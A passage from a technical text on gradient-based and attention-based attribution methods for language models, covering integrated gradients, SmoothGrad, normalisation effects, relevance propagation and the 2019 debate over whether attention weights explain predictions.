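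Keeping the other words in place brings back the problem with redundant words. In the review with three words of praise, suppose the mask token adds 0 to $s$. Moving one word from the mask to its actual embedding raises $s$ from 2 to 3, where the curve is flat, so all three words score zero. Ordinary integrated gradients gave each ⅓ because it removed them together. This lets it detect their shared effect, but it also puts unnatural sentences along its path.

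### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad averages gradients around the input instead of along a path. In an image classifier, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the slopes for a single pixel could change sharply between two pictures that looked identical to a person. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point:

$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x + \delta_k), \qquad \delta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

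Each $\delta_k$ is a new sample of random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A noise level of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 samples made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answers to compare them with. A clearer map may be more plausible without being more faithful, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in the original maps might describe the network accurately.

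Under mild conditions, averaging the gradients over all possible noise is the same as averaging the outputs first and then taking the gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\nabla f(x+\delta)\big] = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[f(x+\delta)\big]$$

SmoothGrad therefore estimates the slope of a blurred version of the model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, cites work concluding that the method does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. The identity shows that it does smooth the gradient in this sense, at least on average. However, an estimate from a finite sample can still be noisy, and the model does not compute the blurred function.

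Noise helps with saturation only if it moves the input onto the sloped part of the curve. At an input of 2 in the one-unit network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives an average slope of about 0.02, and a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.16. The scores also don't add up to a fixed total, so users can't check their sum as they can with integrated gradients.

Adding noise is harder to justify for text than for images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces some of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad's image maps to samples outside the valid range of pixel values. Word embeddings occupy only a finite set of points, so practically every noisy sample is invalid. Zhang and colleagues average over similar real texts instead. They add to each word's gradient score the scores of similar words in neighbouring texts, which they find by comparing the model's internal vectors. In their example, a product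 description of a computer, the plain gradient may miss the memory size, and gradients from similar descriptions can supply it. But if the model did not use the memory size in this particular description, the added score would be wrong. They argue that the method is faithful because the model was trained on the same texts, but that does not rule out this error.

### Adding curvature

Second derivatives offer another way round a zero slope, without a path or a baseline. HETA, the 2026 method of Pramanik and colleagues, combines them with attention weights and the effect of masking each token:

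$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

$S_i$ is the estimated curvature for token $i$. $K_i$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token distributions before and after masking the token. $M_i$ is the token's share of the attention that flows to the predicted position, weighted by the size of the vectors that attention carries. In most tests $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5.

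Curvature can reveal an influence that the slope misses. At 0, $x^2$ has a slope of zero but a second derivative of 2. In a completely flat region both are zero, as they are for the one-unit network at 2. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the failure of gradients with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at (0, 0), where integrated gradients from a baseline of (−1, −1) also gives zero. The second derivatives are zero there too, so only the masking term could show the dependence, and only if the replacement moved the input out of the flat region.

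Pramanik and colleagues varied the weights and found a faithfulness error of 0.254 for curvature without the masking term, 0.179 for masking without curvature, and 0.108 for equal weights. Curvature therefore seems to be a poor replacement for masking, though useful when added to it.

It also adds to the computation. On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, HETA took 455 seconds per 1,000 examples, and replacing the curvature with squared gradients reduced this to 240 seconds. For prompts of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds. Splitting these prompts into overlapping windows and approximating the Hessian cut the time to 580 seconds but made the ablation results slightly worse. HETA's scores are never negative, so they can't show that a word counts against a prediction. They also mix three quantities with different meanings, so it's hard to say what a reader could predict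 about the model from a score of 0.3.

### What remains of the guarantee

If the gradient for a token is nonzero, the output depends on that token at the actual input. A nonzero integrated-gradients score shows only that the output depends on the token somewhere along the path, possibly at points that no text can produce. A token can also score zero even though the output depends on it. If the output rises and then falls by the same amount as a single input moves away from the baseline, the positive and negative slopes cancel.

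Integrated gradients accounts for the entire difference between two outputs, which the slope at one point cannot do. Its account is exact for the chosen baseline and path, but it does not describe the model's behaviour near the input. The one-unit network and the function $f(x) = x/2$ both rise from 0 to 1 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But lowering the input from 2 to 1.9 leaves the network's output at 1 and reduces $f(x)$ to 0.95. The gradients at the input, 0 for the network and 0.5 for $f$, predict both results correctly.

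Arora and colleagues cite a general theorem of this kind, published by Bilodeau and colleagues in 2024. If a method is both complete and linear, meaning that its scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores, it can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. This is a worst-case result, so the scores may still be informative for a particular language model, but completeness alone doesn't guarantee that they are. Enguehard warns that integrated gradients can also be deliberately manipulated.

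## How normalisation and attention layers distort gradient scores

Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad try to improve on the plain gradient by computing it at other inputs. However, some misleading scores come from a Transformer's architecture. The derivatives of its normalisation and attention layers are correct but hard to interpret as contributions, and in one common design, gradient × input is zero for every token of every prompt.

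### A score of zero for every token

A normalisation layer keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The version called LayerNorm takes the vector $x$ at one position, subtracts the average $\bar x$ of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$N(x)_k = \frac{x_k - \bar x}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The layer then multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. RMSNorm, a simpler version used in models such as Llama, doesn't subtract the average, so it divides the vector by its length, up to a constant factor.

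BERT adds a token's embedding to a vector for its position and a vector for the text segment it belongs to, and normalises the sum before the first layer. Call this sum $x$ and ignore $\epsilon$ for the moment. Doubling $x$ doubles both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so $N(2x) = N(x)$, and the same holds for any positive factor $c$. Since the rest of the model receives only $N(x)$, the output cannot change either: $f(cx) = f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ and setting $c = 1$ gives

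$$\nabla f(x)\cdot x = 0$$

The left-hand side is gradient × input. It is zero for every token, however much the token matters.

Suppose a normalisation layer divides a summed embedding of (3, 4) by its length, 5, and the output is 10 times the first number of the result, or 6. The gradient is (1.28, −0.96), and gradient × input is 3.84 − 3.84 = 0. Yet replacing the token with one whose embedding is (−3, 4) would change the output from 6 to −6.

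With $\epsilon$ included, the score is not quite zero. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the fraction of the total score that remains after the backward pass through LayerNorm:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

For a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$, about a millionth remains.

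The gradient × input score of zero correctly describes the effect of shrinking the vector, because shrinking it by 10 per cent, or by 90, leaves the output unchanged. But shrinking is a poor stand-in for removal here. Integrated gradients has the same problem if its baseline sets the whole sum to zero. Every point on the path is then a smaller copy of the actual input with almost the same output, and nearly all the change happens so close to the baseline that evenly spaced steps mostly miss it.

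Scoring the token's embedding without the position and segment vectors avoids the zero score. But the three scores must sum to zero, so the token's score always equals the negative of the position and segment scores combined.

The gradient norm doesn't vanish, but it depends on the length of the embedding. If the embedding in the example were (6, 8), the output would still be 6, but the gradient norm would fall from 1.6 to 0.8. The output depends only on the embedding's direction, and a step of fixed length turns a long vector less than a short one. Two tokens can therefore have the same effect on the output but different gradient norms.

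### Models with an unnormalised path

GPT-2, Llama and most other current language models arrange these layers differently. They normalise the vector that goes into each attention or feed-forward block, a design that *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls Pre-LayerNorm. The block's output is then added to the original, unnormalised vector. Zhang and colleagues describe this running sum, the residual stream, as the main channel between blocks. For a single block $B$,

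$$h = x + B(N(x))$$

Doubling the embedding $x$ leaves $B(N(x))$ unchanged, so $x$ makes up a larger share of $h = x + B(N(x))$. The output can therefore change, and gradient × input at the embedding need not be zero.

The total of the scores still doesn't have to match the output, because these models also normalise the final vector before computing the logits. Suppose the embedding $x$ is (3, 0), the block adds (0, 4), and the logit is again 10 times the first number of the resulting vector after dividing that vector by its length. The resulting vector is (3, 4), as before, so the logit is 6 and the gradient at that vector is (1.28, −0.96). The embedding's score is 3 × 1.28 = 3.84 and the block's score is 4 × −0.96 = −3.84, so the scores add up to 0, while the logit is 6.

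The two scores cancel because the zero result applies to any vector that enters the last normalisation layer. If we split that vector into the original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks, the gradient × input scores of these parts for any logit add up to zero, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

### Two routes through attention

A change to a token affects an attention head's output through both the token's value vector and the attention weights, because the head computes both from the same vectors. The gradient is the sum of these two effects.

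In a simple example, an attention head reads two tokens, each represented by a single number, 4 and 0, which is also its value. Each token's raw attention score is 0.275 times its number. The softmax turns the raw scores of 1.1 and 0 into weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. If the weights stayed fixed, the slope for the first token would be 0.75 and its gradient × input would be 3, the whole output. But raising the token's number also raises its weight, which adds 0.206 to the slope, so its gradient × input is 4 × 0.956 = 3.82. The second token's gradient × input is zero because its number is 0, so the total for both tokens is 3.82, which is more than the output.

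Ali and colleagues give a general formula for this discrepancy. Write $R$ for gradient × input, $y_j$ for the head's output at position $j$, and $q$ for the attention scores before the softmax. If the scores and the token vectors both average zero under the attention weights, then

$$\sum R(\text{inputs}) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance measures whether tokens with higher attention scores also tend to have larger numbers in their vectors. It appears twice, once from the keys and once from the queries. In the toy head, the query is fixed, so the surplus of 0.82 is the covariance from the keys alone. A covariance of zero would be unusual in a trained head, since the scores are computed from the vectors.

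Ali and colleagues compared the sum of the gradient × input scores with the model's output in two trained Transformers, one that classified film reviews and one that classified handwritten digits divided into patches. The sum did not track the output well in either model, and for the digits it tended to fall as the output rose.

### Changing the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides up the output instead of measuring slopes. It treats the output as the total "relevance" and works backwards through the layers, dividing each number's relevance among the inputs that produced it. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. In a linear layer, each input's share is proportional to its contribution to the sum. If 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and the result has a relevance of 5, the first input gets 3 and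 the second gets 2.

This sounds like a different kind of method, but a program can run it as gradient × input with an altered backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes it as

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x z$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching numbers and $\widetilde{\nabla}$ is a gradient computed with modified rules at certain layers.

Ali and colleagues treat the divisor in each normalisation layer and the attention weights as constants. The forward pass computes both as usual, but the backward pass ignores how they depend on the input. In the example with the embedding and the block, the divisor stays at 5, so the logit becomes twice the first number. The embedding scores 6 and the block's output scores 0, which add up to the logit. In the toy head, fixed weights give the first token a score of 3, which is again the whole output.

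With both changes, the sums came close to the outputs of the two trained models. Ali and colleagues suggest that the remaining gaps come from constants in the linear layers, which don't depend on the input. The altered pass also took 0.012 seconds per film review, compared with 0.017 for the ordinary one, because it skips part of the calculation.

If the attention weights are frozen, a head's queries and keys get no score. Jain and Wallace blocked the same route through the attention weights in their 2019 experiments. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) restores it by differentiating the softmax. When a weight multiplies a value, the method gives each of them half of the product's relevance. Without the halving, each would receive the full amount and the total would double, just as gradient × input gave both inputs of $x_1x_2$ the whole product.

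In the toy head, Achtibat and colleagues' rules first split the output of 3 equally, with 1.5 for the first token's value and 1.5 for its weight. The softmax rule passes only 0.41 of the weight's share back to the token and assigns the remaining 1.09 to a constant term. They justify this term by pointing out that a softmax gives positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. The token ends up with 1.91, half of its ordinary gradient × input. In a full model, halving one head's contribution can change the ranking of tokens, because the residual stream alongside it is not halved.

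The constant term is also there to keep the scores numerically stable. Earlier methods forced the softmax to pass on all of its relevance. When Achtibat and colleagues tried two such rules on one prompt in Llama 2 7B, some scores reached about $10^{15}$ in magnitude, and the maps looked like random noise. The scores from their own rules stayed between −4 and 4.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) applies altered gradients to a model's internal components rather than to its input tokens. It keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from relevance propagation. For the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, this change raised the correlation with actual patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

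The table compares the three sets of rules. Achtibat and colleagues call the 2022 method CP-LRP. The last row covers feed-forward blocks that multiply two computed vectors, as in Llama.

| Part of the model | CP-LRP (2022) | AttnLRP (2024) | RelP (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Freezes the divisor | Freezes the divisor | Freezes the divisor |
| Attention weights | Freezes them | Differentiates the softmax and halves the weight–value products | Freezes them |
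| Activation functions | Keeps the ordinary gradient | Freezes the ratio of output to input | Freezes the ratio of output to input |
| Products of two computed vectors | Has no rule | Halves the relevance | Halves the relevance |

At an input of 1, the activation function GELU has an output of 0.84 and a slope of 1.08, so ordinary gradient × input gives a score of 1.08. If we instead freeze the ratio of output to input at 0.84, treating it as a constant when we take the gradient, the score is 0.84, the same as the output.

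### What the altered scores no longer guarantee

The first-order expansion requires the model's true derivative, so it doesn't apply to an altered gradient. In the toy head, raising the first token's number from 4 to 4.04 raises the output by 0.038. The true gradient predicts this increase, but the gradient computed with frozen weights predicts 0.030.

For large changes, either the true gradient or the frozen-divisor version can be closer to the actual effect. In the example with the normalised sum, removing the embedding (3, 0) but keeping the block's output would lower the logit from 6 to 0. The frozen version correctly predicts this drop of 6, while the true gradient predicts a drop of 3.84. If we remove the block's output instead, the sum becomes (3, 0) and the logit rises from 6 to 10. The true gradient is now nearly right, predicting a rise of 3.84, while the frozen version predicts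 no change. The frozen version misses the rise because the block lowers the logit only by making the vector longer, and freezing the divisor ignores changes in length.

Freezing the attention weights hides any effect a token has by redirecting attention. Suppose a word in the prompt determines which of two names a head copies, but contributes nothing to the copied value. The output depends on this word, and an ordinary gradient would normally show it, but with frozen weights the word gets no score from that head. This breaks part of the earlier guarantee, since a token's score can be zero at every input even though the output depends on it. AttnLRP still passes relevance through the attention weights, but the constant term absorbs some of it.

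The altered scores also lack implementation invariance, because the rules depend on which kinds of layer a network uses to reach its result.

Conservation is a limited reason to trust a method, because it fixes the total of the scores but not how that total should be divided among the tokens. If the output is a single logit, the total also includes an arbitrary offset shared by all the logits, which a conserving method would distribute among the tokens. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues avoid this by explaining the difference between two logits.

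These objections don't show that altered gradients make worse explanations. As Arora and colleagues say, AttnLRP and RelP are manual modifications of gradient × input. Their rules have theoretical motivations, but only experiments can show whether the scores predict what a model does when tokens or components change.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, one or a few tokens at the start of the text receive large attention weights from later positions, whatever those tokens are. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. The usual explanation is that the weights in a head must sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first position is a convenient place for it because every later position can attend to it.

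An attention sink with a weight of 0.9 and a value close to zero adds almost nothing to the head's output, although an attention map would show it as dominant. The slope of the head's output with respect to that value is still 0.9, because the weight multiplies any change in the value. A change in the sink's key can also shift weight to or from all the other tokens. The output may therefore be highly sensitive to the sink's vector without using any information in the word.

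Liu and colleagues found raised scores of this kind when they asked LLaMA-3.2 1B to continue a random walk written as two-digit numbers. According to Temperature Scope, the model relied mainly on the later part of the series, as one would expect for a process without repeating patterns, but some of the earliest tokens also had high scores. Liu and colleagues attribute these to attention sinks but did not test that explanation. In a left-to-right model, more positions can draw on early tokens, which gives those tokens more routes to the output, and this alone might raise their gradients.

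The effect was stronger with integrated gradients. In the prompt where the gradient norm linked "liberal" to "Columbia", averaging along a path from all-zero embeddings gave such high scores to the first tokens that "Columbia" no longer stood out. Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the path and found that, about 1 per cent of the way from the baseline, the scores were concentrated on the earliest positions and fell roughly exponentially with distance from the start. Further along, function words such as "and" often scored highest.

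The gradients near the baseline, where the prompt has almost disappeared, were also very large, so they dominated the average. Normalisation probably contributes to this, because the slope of a normalisation layer grows as its input shrinks, up to a limit set by $\epsilon$. When an embedding is at 1 per cent of its normal length, the slope can be many times its usual size.

Attention sinks may also explain part of Nguyen's result that the formatting markers in a chat prompt received a large share of the integrated-gradients score, though nobody has shown this for that model. Altering the backward pass does not necessarily remove the problem. Achtibat and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B how high an expedition had climbed on Mount Everest in 1922, then scored the input tokens for one token of its correct answer. When they froze the attention weights, much of the score went to the start-of-text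 marker. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the matching figure in the article. This is a single example, and the figure is also what a person would have highlighted.

Users can check whether the first token is an attention sink by changing the rest of the prompt. If its score stays high when the question and the answer are both different, the score probably reflects the token's position rather than its meaning.

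## The dispute over attention weights as explanations

Attention sinks involve only a few odd tokens, so they would not discredit attention maps in general. The dispute that began in 2019 was about ordinary words. Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights justify explanations such as "the model rated this film review as negative because of the word 'waste'", where "waste" has the largest weight. They concluded that the weights mostly do not.

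### A model with one weight per word

Most of the experiments used networks much simpler than a Transformer. An encoder turns the words into vectors $h_1, \dots, h_T$. In the version at the centre of the dispute, the encoder is a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text once forwards and once backwards, so the vector at each word can hold information from the whole text. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight $\alpha_t$, and the model makes its prediction from the weighted sum. With two classes, the predicted probability is

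$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ the sigmoid. With one layer and one head, every word has exactly one weight, so nobody has to decide which of many attention maps to read.

Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven classification tasks, with texts ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 tokens. They also trained models to answer questions and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they trained models with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately and leaves the attention layer to combine them. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

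### Agreement with gradients and deletion

To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by how much the output changed when they left the word out. Their gradient score was the absolute value of gradient × input, which is the size of the slope with respect to the choice of word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means the rankings agree on 70 per cent of the pairs.

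The table shows mean correlations with attention for five of the tasks, including the highest and lowest gradient results for each encoder.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leaving a word out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey posts (baseball) | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Second bAbI reasoning task | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
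| IMDb film reviews (negative) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries (negative) | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

The gradient correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.47 for BiLSTM encoders and from 0.48 to 0.84 for averaging encoders. Part of this gap follows from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradient. They held the attention weights fixed, because they wanted to know how the output responds to a word while the model pays it the amount of attention shown in the heat map. If $z$ is the number that enters the sigmoid and $x_t$ is the embedding of word $t$, the chain rule then gives

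$$\text{averaging: } \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t\,\frac{\partial(\theta\cdot h_t)}{\partial x_t}, \qquad \text{BiLSTM: } \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_s \alpha_s\,\frac{\partial(\theta\cdot h_s)}{\partial x_t}$$

With the averaging encoder, a word's slope is its own attention weight times another factor, so the two partly agree by construction. With the BiLSTM, the slope also depends on the attention weights at every other position the word has influenced, and the word's own weight may matter little.

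When they left a word out instead, the model recalculated its weights for the shortened text, and the resulting correlations were similarly low (0.05 to 0.44).

A weakness of the test is that Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. Suppose attention and gradients agree on the two most important words of a ten-word sentence and order the other eight at random. Of the 45 pairs, 17 involve one of the top two words, so the expected τ is 17/45, or 0.38. In a review of 179 words, the average length in the IMDb set, it would be about 0.02. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that unimportant words could add noise, but replied that such noise should lower every correlation equally. Gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average, with one task as an exception. This difference is good evidence that the low correlations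 are not just noise, but it doesn't show that attention gets the most important words wrong. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that the top few words match.

They had already called gradients insufficient for interpreting a neural model, and added that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores should count as "ground truth". The test therefore shows that the measures disagree, but not which of them is wrong.

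### Different weights, same prediction

In the second part of the study, Jain and Wallace kept the vectors $h_t$ and changed only the weights. They shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the prediction. This change was often small, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. In the review where "waste" stood out, the median change was 0.006.

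They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the predicted probabilities by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, the new weights highlighted "was" instead of "waste", and the model still gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Predictions of diabetes were an exception and did change with the weights, probably because a few words in a discharge summary are decisive evidence of the disease.

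Such weights are easy to find because the prediction $\hat y$ depends only on the average of the numbers $\theta\cdot h_t$, weighted by attention. If these numbers are 2, 4 and 3 for three words, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an average of 3, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. The predicted probability is 0.95 in both cases, although the nonzero weights are on different words. In a longer text, many more sets of weights give the same average. Such weights are even easier to find if the encoder has spread the same information over all the vectors, because the numbers are then nearly equal and almost any weights give nearly the same prediction.

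Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either would be misleading. This argument is too strong, because a model that averages 2 and 4 has used both numbers, even though it could have reached 3 in another way. But if almost any weights would have given the same prediction, the model's particular weights did little to determine it, so a map of them explains little.

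### Removing the vectors with the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights identify which of the vectors entering the attention layer mattered to the output. This is an easier test than whether the weights identify important words. They set selected weights to zero, scaled the rest up so that they still summed to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted ratings from reviews, with five or ten classes. Some attended over words and others over sentences.

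Removing the vector with the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of the test documents, neither removal changed the class predicted by the recurrent models that attended over sentences. The evidence for a class often appears in several sentences, so removing one of them need not change the prediction.

Serrano and Smith therefore removed vectors one after another, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking at random, by gradient, and by the product of gradient and weight. Ranking by attention needed fewer removals than random ranking, but often many more than ranking by gradient. For every model with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents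 as the attention ranking did. Even with the better rankings, they sometimes had to remove a large part of a text of several hundred words, which makes for a poor explanation.

This gradient is the slope of the predicted class's probability with respect to each attention weight, not with respect to the input embeddings. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of the debate, describe the result as a weak correlation between attention and gradient-based token importance, but Serrano and Smith did not measure that correlation. They showed that gradients can rank the inputs of an attention layer better than the weights do, and did not directly test gradient scores for words. The gradient also has an advantage in this test because its sign shows whether a vector counts for or against the predicted class. A vector that counts against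 the class can have a large attention weight, and removing it early does not help change the class.

The encoder affected these results too. When the vectors could draw only on a word's close neighbours, the predicted class changed after fewer removals. With no encoder, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better. Attention seems to work best as a ranking when each vector still represents its own word.

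### An explanation or the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the search for alternative weights. They argued that attention provides one possible explanation, so the existence of another does not make it false. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the model, which learns the parameters that produce them together with the rest of its parameters. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce the alternative weights, and the search had a great deal of freedom because it started afresh for every text.

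They proposed four tests, the first of which checks whether a model needs attention at all. When they set all the attention weights equal and retrained the model, the F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. (F1 combines the share of true cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right, and 1 is perfect.) Changing the weights can test whether useful attention explains a model's output only on tasks where attention helps, so they dropped two news data sets from the remaining tests.

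Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights normally vary. The weights hardly changed on short film-review sentences (SST), but for patients without diabetes the weights varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

The strictest test was to train a complete rival model. Its training objective rewarded predictions close to those of the original model and attention weights far from the original ones:

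$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Here $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards attention weights that differ from the original's. One set of parameters had to produce the weights for every text, which is much harder than finding new weights for one text at a time. On IMDb, a rival still reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, while its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.022 on average. Its F1 score was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the weights are harder to change than the earlier search had suggested, but they confirmed that models with very different attention can make nearly the same predictions.

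Finally, they tested whether the rival's weights were as informative as the original ones. They built a diagnostic network that processes each word independently of its neighbours, imposed a set of weights on it and trained it on the same task. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Weights imposed on the diagnostic network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
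| Weights it learns for itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The rival model's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's attention weights helped the diagnostic network more than the weights that network learned itself. The rival model's weights were much worse than the LSTM's on three of the four tasks but just as good on Anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia result to the large share of positive cases and to a few highly predictive words that even the rival model had to give weight to. The Diabetes result is a little weaker than it looks, because the rival model's own F1 score on that task was only 0.690. On IMDb, the rival model classified as well as the original LSTM, but its weights were poor guides for the diagnostic network.

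The diagnostic result is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, since the words they weight heavily help with the task. But the test, like Denil and colleagues' test of extracted sentences, measures how well a second network performs, so it cannot establish that the first network relied on those words. The rival's weights may even be accurate for the rival. If its encoder had moved the information about "waste" into the vector at "was", a large weight on "was" would correctly show where the model read that information, but it would not help a network that receives only the word "was".

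The two sides ended up closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that their own results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true, faithful account of a prediction. They argued that attention might still be valuable as a plausible explanation, which the 2019 experiments had not tested.

### What disagreement between methods proves

After Jain and Wallace, several researchers used agreement with gradients or similar scores to show that new forms of attention were more faithful. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) asked whether gradients and similar methods would pass the same test. They compared attention with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and two versions of SHAP, on a BiLSTM and on DistilBERT. For DistilBERT, they combined the attention weights from all layers into one score per token.

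| Mean Kendall's τ | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Between attention and the other methods | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Among the other methods | 0.35 | 0.09 |

On DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another, so all of them would fail by the standard that counted against attention. A later version of the study, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), reported that the correlation between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on film-review sentences was 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. The two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, correlated at no more than 0.18 on DistilBERT. In one example, nearly all the heat maps highlighted the word "technically", although the average correlation between the rankings was 0.01.

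Neely and colleagues argue that without an independent ground truth, a correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar. A ranking of words captures a small part of what a model does, and several different rankings might each be faithful to a different part. This argument undermines the inference that attention is unfaithful because it disagrees with gradients, but it doesn't show that attention is faithful.

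The argument is weaker against leave-one-out scores, which Neely and colleagues did not include. Removing a word and rerunning the model measures that word's effect on the output. If attention ranks words differently, it is a poor guide to that effect, whatever the ideal explanation is. The correlations of 0.05 to 0.44 are therefore direct evidence that a BiLSTM's attention weights do not reliably show which single words would change the output if removed. Single removals may not be the right standard, however, because redundant words can all score zero.

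Instead of using correlations, Neely and colleagues suggest trying several methods and having people judge which explanations fit their intuition for the task. That would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Choosing a method built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova tried to end the dispute by asking what people want from an attention map. In most of the papers they examined, the goal was to find the input words that mattered most to a prediction, and the implied user was a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Gradient scores, relevance propagation and deletion address that goal directly. Attention also provides one number per word, but it serves a different purpose. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as a standard could use them instead.

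They also saw no strong practical reason to prefer attention, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass.

Their main technical argument was the mixing problem, which is that attention weighs vectors that already combine several words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues measured this mixing in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). They used gradients to find how much each input word influenced each vector entering the final attention layer, then scored the spread of influence from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). With ordinary softmax attention, the average scores were 0.71 to 0.93 for BiLSTMs and 0.48 to 0.76 for Transformers. In both kinds of model, attention weights correlated better with the importance of the vectors than with the importance of the words at the same positions.

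This supports the view that attention weights give some information about the vectors and much less about the words. Meister and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, sparse attention, which gives many positions a weight of exactly zero so that the attention map shows only a few words. On IMDb, the correlation between attention weights and word importance fell as they made the attention sparser.

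There is a strong case for using methods designed to find the important words, but it doesn't fully establish how well they perform. Such a method may still fail, as the zero scores from gradient × input in BERT show. Bastings and Filippova do not endorse any particular method and acknowledge that some give unreliable results.

They also see several uses for attention. Studying what attention heads do inside a model is a legitimate research goal in itself, and they cite work that identified heads with distinct functions. Attention maps can also be useful without faithfully explaining the prediction, since users may have different needs. In one study they cite, people completed a task faster with attention maps from a model trained to attend to suitable words than with random maps or ordinary attention.

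### From one attention layer to a thousand heads

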